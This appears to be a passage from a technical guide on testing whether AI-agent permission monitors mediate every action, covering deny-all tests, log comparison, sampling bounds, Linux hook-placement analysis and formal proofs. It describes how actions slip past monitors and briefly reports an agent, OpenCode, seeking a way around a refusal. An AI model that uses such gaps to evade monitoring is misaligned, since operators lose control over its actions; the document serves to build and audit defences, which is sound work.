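A script is better than a model for step 3 because a model may stop after a few refusals, before trying the remaining routes. The operator should also run the script with everything allowed, in a disposable copy of the environment. Every attempt should then succeed. If one fails, the script is faulty, and that attempt's failure under the deny-all setting was not evidence that the monitor works.

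This test can reveal faults that don't appear in the monitor's log. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues warn about agent frameworks that get the monitor's decision by calling a function, known as a callback, before running a tool. If the callback raises an error to reject the call, but the framework logs the error and runs the tool anyway, the monitor's log contains a correct denial of an action that took place. The recorded traffic could also reveal a DNS lookup that leaks a token before the monitor decides, as in the web-testing example, or a housekeeping server that contacts its owner as soon as it starts, before the agent has called any tool.

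However, an incomplete monitor can pass this test. Denying every action reveals routes around the monitor, but not the unchecked effects of actions it would normally allow. Suppose only the dispatcher checks permissions, and the build script behind `make test` rewrites `ci/deploy.yml`. Under the deny-all setting, the dispatcher refuses `make test`, so the script never runs and the file doesn't change. In normal use, the dispatcher allows `make test`, and nothing checks the script's write to the file.

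### Comparing two logs

To find those effects, the operator can run the agent normally and compare the monitor's log with a second log from a lower layer. The second log might contain the kernel's record of file writes and new processes, together with a firewall's record of connections. Let $L$ be the effects in this second log and $M$ the decisions in the monitor's log. The unchecked share is

$$u = \frac{\big|\{e \in L : \text{no } d \in M \text{ permits } e \text{ with } t(d) < t(e)\}\big|}{|L|}.$$

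The result depends on what counts as a decision that permits an effect. Suppose `make test` writes 41 temporary files and `ci/deploy.yml`, and the dispatcher's log has one entry, an approval of the command. If that approval counts for everything the command does, all 42 writes have a prior decision and $u = 0$. If each write needs a decision about that file, none of them has one and $u = 1$. Only the stricter rule fits the definition of complete mediation.

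The two logs must also come from separate components. If both get their events from the same hook, an action that avoids the hook is missing from both. The operator has to start from the lower log and search for matching decisions, because starting from the monitor's log would miss any action the monitor never received. Even the kernel's log doesn't include a change that the housekeeping server makes on the hosting site with its own token, so the operator needs that site's log too.

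Ji and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested Claude Code's auto mode, and they found that about a third of the unsafe actions never reached the classifier.

### What 3,000 checked effects establish

A large deployment may produce too many effects to match them all, so the operator might take a random sample. Suppose 3,000 independently sampled effects all have a prior decision. If the true unchecked share is $p$, the probability of finding no unchecked effect among $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

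$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With $n = 3{,}000$, the bound is about 0.1 percent. If one of the 3,000 effects had lacked a decision, the bound would be about 0.16 percent, but the operator would know that mediation was incomplete.

AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per programming task. If an agent produced that many effects, even an unchecked share of 0.1 percent would mean about 28 unchecked effects per task. To lower the bound to one in a million, the operator would need about three million samples without a miss.

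The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. A single build can write hundreds of files in the same way, so the monitor will probably catch all of them or none. If the 3,000 effects came from only 30 sessions, counting sessions would be safer. If 30 complete sessions contain no unchecked effect, the upper bound on the share of sessions that contain one is 9.5 percent.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of work in the sample. Let $w_r$ be the share of effects that use route $r$ in ordinary work, and $u_r$ the unchecked share on that route. The sample estimates the average

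$$p = \sum_r w_r\,u_r.$$

Suppose one obscure route avoids the monitor completely ($u_r = 1$) but carries only one in 100,000 ordinary effects. A sample of 3,000 effects has about a 3 percent chance of including it. An attacker who finds this route can use it for every forbidden action, leaving 100 percent of them unchecked. Even without an attacker, an agent may look for a way past a refusal, as OpenCode did in Dhuri's experiment.

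Finding rare routes around the monitor therefore requires a deliberate search. The operator can hire people to attack the system or, if the source code is available, analyse the code for paths that no run has taken.

### Two decades of checking the Linux kernel

Linux has the longest public record of searches for actions that avoid the monitor. These searches concern its hooks, the points where the kernel calls a security module such as Landlock. If developers forget a hook on one path, no security module can block an action that takes that path.

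Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, explain why it is hard to rule out actions that avoid the monitor. A system call monitor has an obvious boundary to cover, but any function inside the kernel may access sensitive data. The researchers therefore had to work out which operations needed a check, which permission each required, and whether a hook had checked it.

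The same group at IBM tried two methods. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) analysed the source code without running it. They used CQUAL, a tool that attaches extra labels to a program's data types, to check whether a hook had authorised an object before the kernel used it in a sensitive operation. They could verify complete mediation for operations on key data structures, and they found several potential vulnerabilities, including one they showed an attacker could exploit.

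In the other method, Edwards and colleagues added code to the kernel that logged each system call, each authorisation by a hook and each sensitive operation, and then compared the logs. They assumed that developers had placed most hooks correctly, so an operation that needed a permission on one path but not on another was probably a mistake. In the `read` system call, for example, hooks had authorised all operations on the file itself, but not one operation on its folder that the kernel used to determine whether to send a signal about the read. A person then had to judge whether such an exception mattered.

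This method found three misplaced hooks in the file system, which developers fixed, and another anomaly that they debated at length. In *Consistency analysis of authorization hook placement in the Linux security modules framework*, Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang present it as a way to find inconsistent checks. But it covers only the code and inputs that the test runs use, and it can't detect a check that is missing on every path, because the paths are then consistent. The static method can cover paths that no test has taken, but it tends to raise more false alarms. Working out from the code which permission an operation needed was also hard.

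Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha point out in *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* that placing hooks by hand is tedious and prone to such holes. They developed a technique for placing hooks automatically.

Later work had to handle dynamic call sites in the kernel. When a program writes to a file, the kernel calls the function that the file system has stored in a field named `write_iter`. This may be `ext4_file_write_iter` for a local disk and `nfs_file_write` for a network drive. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) counted about 115,000 such indirect calls in a version of Linux with nearly 16 million lines of code.

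An analyser could assume that each of these calls may reach any function with matching argument and result types. This covers every call site but gives an average of about 81,000 possible targets per site. PeX also checks which field of which data structure holds the function, so it distinguishes `write_iter` from `read_iter`. This reduced the average to 6.2 targets, but PeX resolved only 92 percent of the call sites, leaving roughly 9,000 unresolved.

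PeX then looks for functions that the kernel protects with a permission check in some places, and searches for other paths to them that lack the check. For example, `vfs_readlink` returns the path stored in a symbolic link. The system call `readlinkat` runs a hook for reading links before it calls `vfs_readlink`. The system call `ioctl` can reach the same function through XFS file system code, but runs only the hook for `ioctl`. A program that is allowed to use `ioctl` but not to read links could therefore read the link anyway.

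The PeX paper reported 36 errors, 14 of which kernel developers had confirmed by the time it was published. The errors concern three kinds of permission check, including security module hooks, and some are harmless redundant checks. PeX can also miss errors, because it may overlook paths through unresolved calls and doesn't recognise that a function needs protection if no path to it has a check. Still, it found new errors in a kernel that had included security module hooks since 2003 and whose source anyone could inspect. An agent host that changes every few weeks and has had no such analysis probably has similar errors.

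### Which parts of a monitor a proof covers

A proof can cover every input, including those a sample would miss, but only for the part of the system it describes. In Agenra, for example, some of the proofs are about the code that checks real calls, and the build rejects unfinished proofs and extra axioms.

| Claim | What the Lean proofs cover | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| A call uses up its quota before the tool runs | The functions that select and charge a permission | Python runs exactly the call that Lean checked |
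| An approval applies to one exact call and works once | Matching the approval to the call and marking it as used | The approval came from an authorised reviewer who judged correctly |
| An argument came from the required tool | The search through the recorded origins of the value | The records are complete, and the tool does what its declaration states |
| Every effect passes through the monitor | Nothing | The whole claim |

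According to Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, none of the proofs verifies the complete integration of Lean, Python and the external tools. In one test, they registered a tool that performs several actions at once, but declared fewer effects than the tool has. The monitor checked the declared effects correctly but let through an undeclared deletion.

Proofs and tests therefore complement each other. The proof makes it very unlikely that an unusual combination of arguments leads the checking functions to a wrong decision, which testing a sample of combinations could not rule out. A deny-all test can reveal that a framework ignores the decision, and a log comparison can reveal the undeclared deletion.

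### When someone adds a tool or a subagent

Any change to the system can open a new route around the monitor. In *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002), Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards warn that a kernel developer who changes unrelated code may accidentally introduce a security hole. An agent system can change during a session, when the user connects a server or the agent starts a subagent.

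David and colleagues set out what someone has to establish after such changes. Let $G_0$ be the original configuration of agents, tools and connections, and let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be changes that turn one configuration into another. $\text{Safe}(G)$ means that configuration $G$ meets the operator's safety conditions, and $C$ is the contract. Their Theorem 8.7 has three assumptions:

1. The original configuration is safe, so $\text{Safe}(G_0)$ holds.
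2. Each change preserves safety: $\text{Safe}(G) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(p_i(G))$ for every $G$.
3. A safe configuration can produce only traces that satisfy the contract: $\text{Safe}(G) \Rightarrow \tau \models C$ for every trace $\tau$ that $G$ can produce.

The final configuration $G_n$ is then safe, and all its traces satisfy the contract. The proof applies the second assumption once for each change and then applies the third to the result. Nearly all the difficulty is in the assumptions, and David and colleagues call this part of their paper "assumption plumbing, not a standalone adaptation guarantee."

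Theorem 8.8 applies the scheme to a simple model in which each configuration has a flag that is true if the monitor handles all effects. A configuration is "safe" if its flag is true, and the third assumption then follows from the soundness theorem. One still has to show that the original configuration has full mediation and that each change preserves it. In the model, a change preserves full mediation if it leaves the flag true. A real system has no such flag, so the operator has to find out whether the monitor still handles all effects after a change.

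When the user adds the housekeeping server, the operator has to confirm that the server's processes run under the monitor, that the inventory lists all its network routes and credentials, and that the monitor can record every action its tools take as an event. For example, if `set_option` stores settings in a database, a monitor that recognises only file writes and web requests may not record the change.

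A subagent needs the same checks for its own tools, and all the agents must share one count for each limit. The operator might give each subagent a narrower contract than the main agent's. David and colleagues prove that any trace that satisfies a narrower contract also satisfies the original contract, provided that both count resources and identify disclosures in the same way. But the result applies to one trace at a time, so two subagents can each stay within their own limit and together exceed the original limit.

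The 3,000 sampled effects came from the old configuration, so they provide no evidence about routes that the new server opens. The operator has to extend the inventory, repeat the deny-all test and start a new sample.

There is no time to run this test when a tool arrives mid-session. The host can instead start every new local tool in a sandbox that the operator has already tested. David and colleagues suggest WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation, with a proxy for system calls, or a seccomp filter. The new tool's actions then still go through the monitor, as long as the tool can't escape the sandbox and gets no rights beyond those tested. A remote server can't run in this sandbox, so its operator could give it a new credential at any time without changing anything that the host can test.
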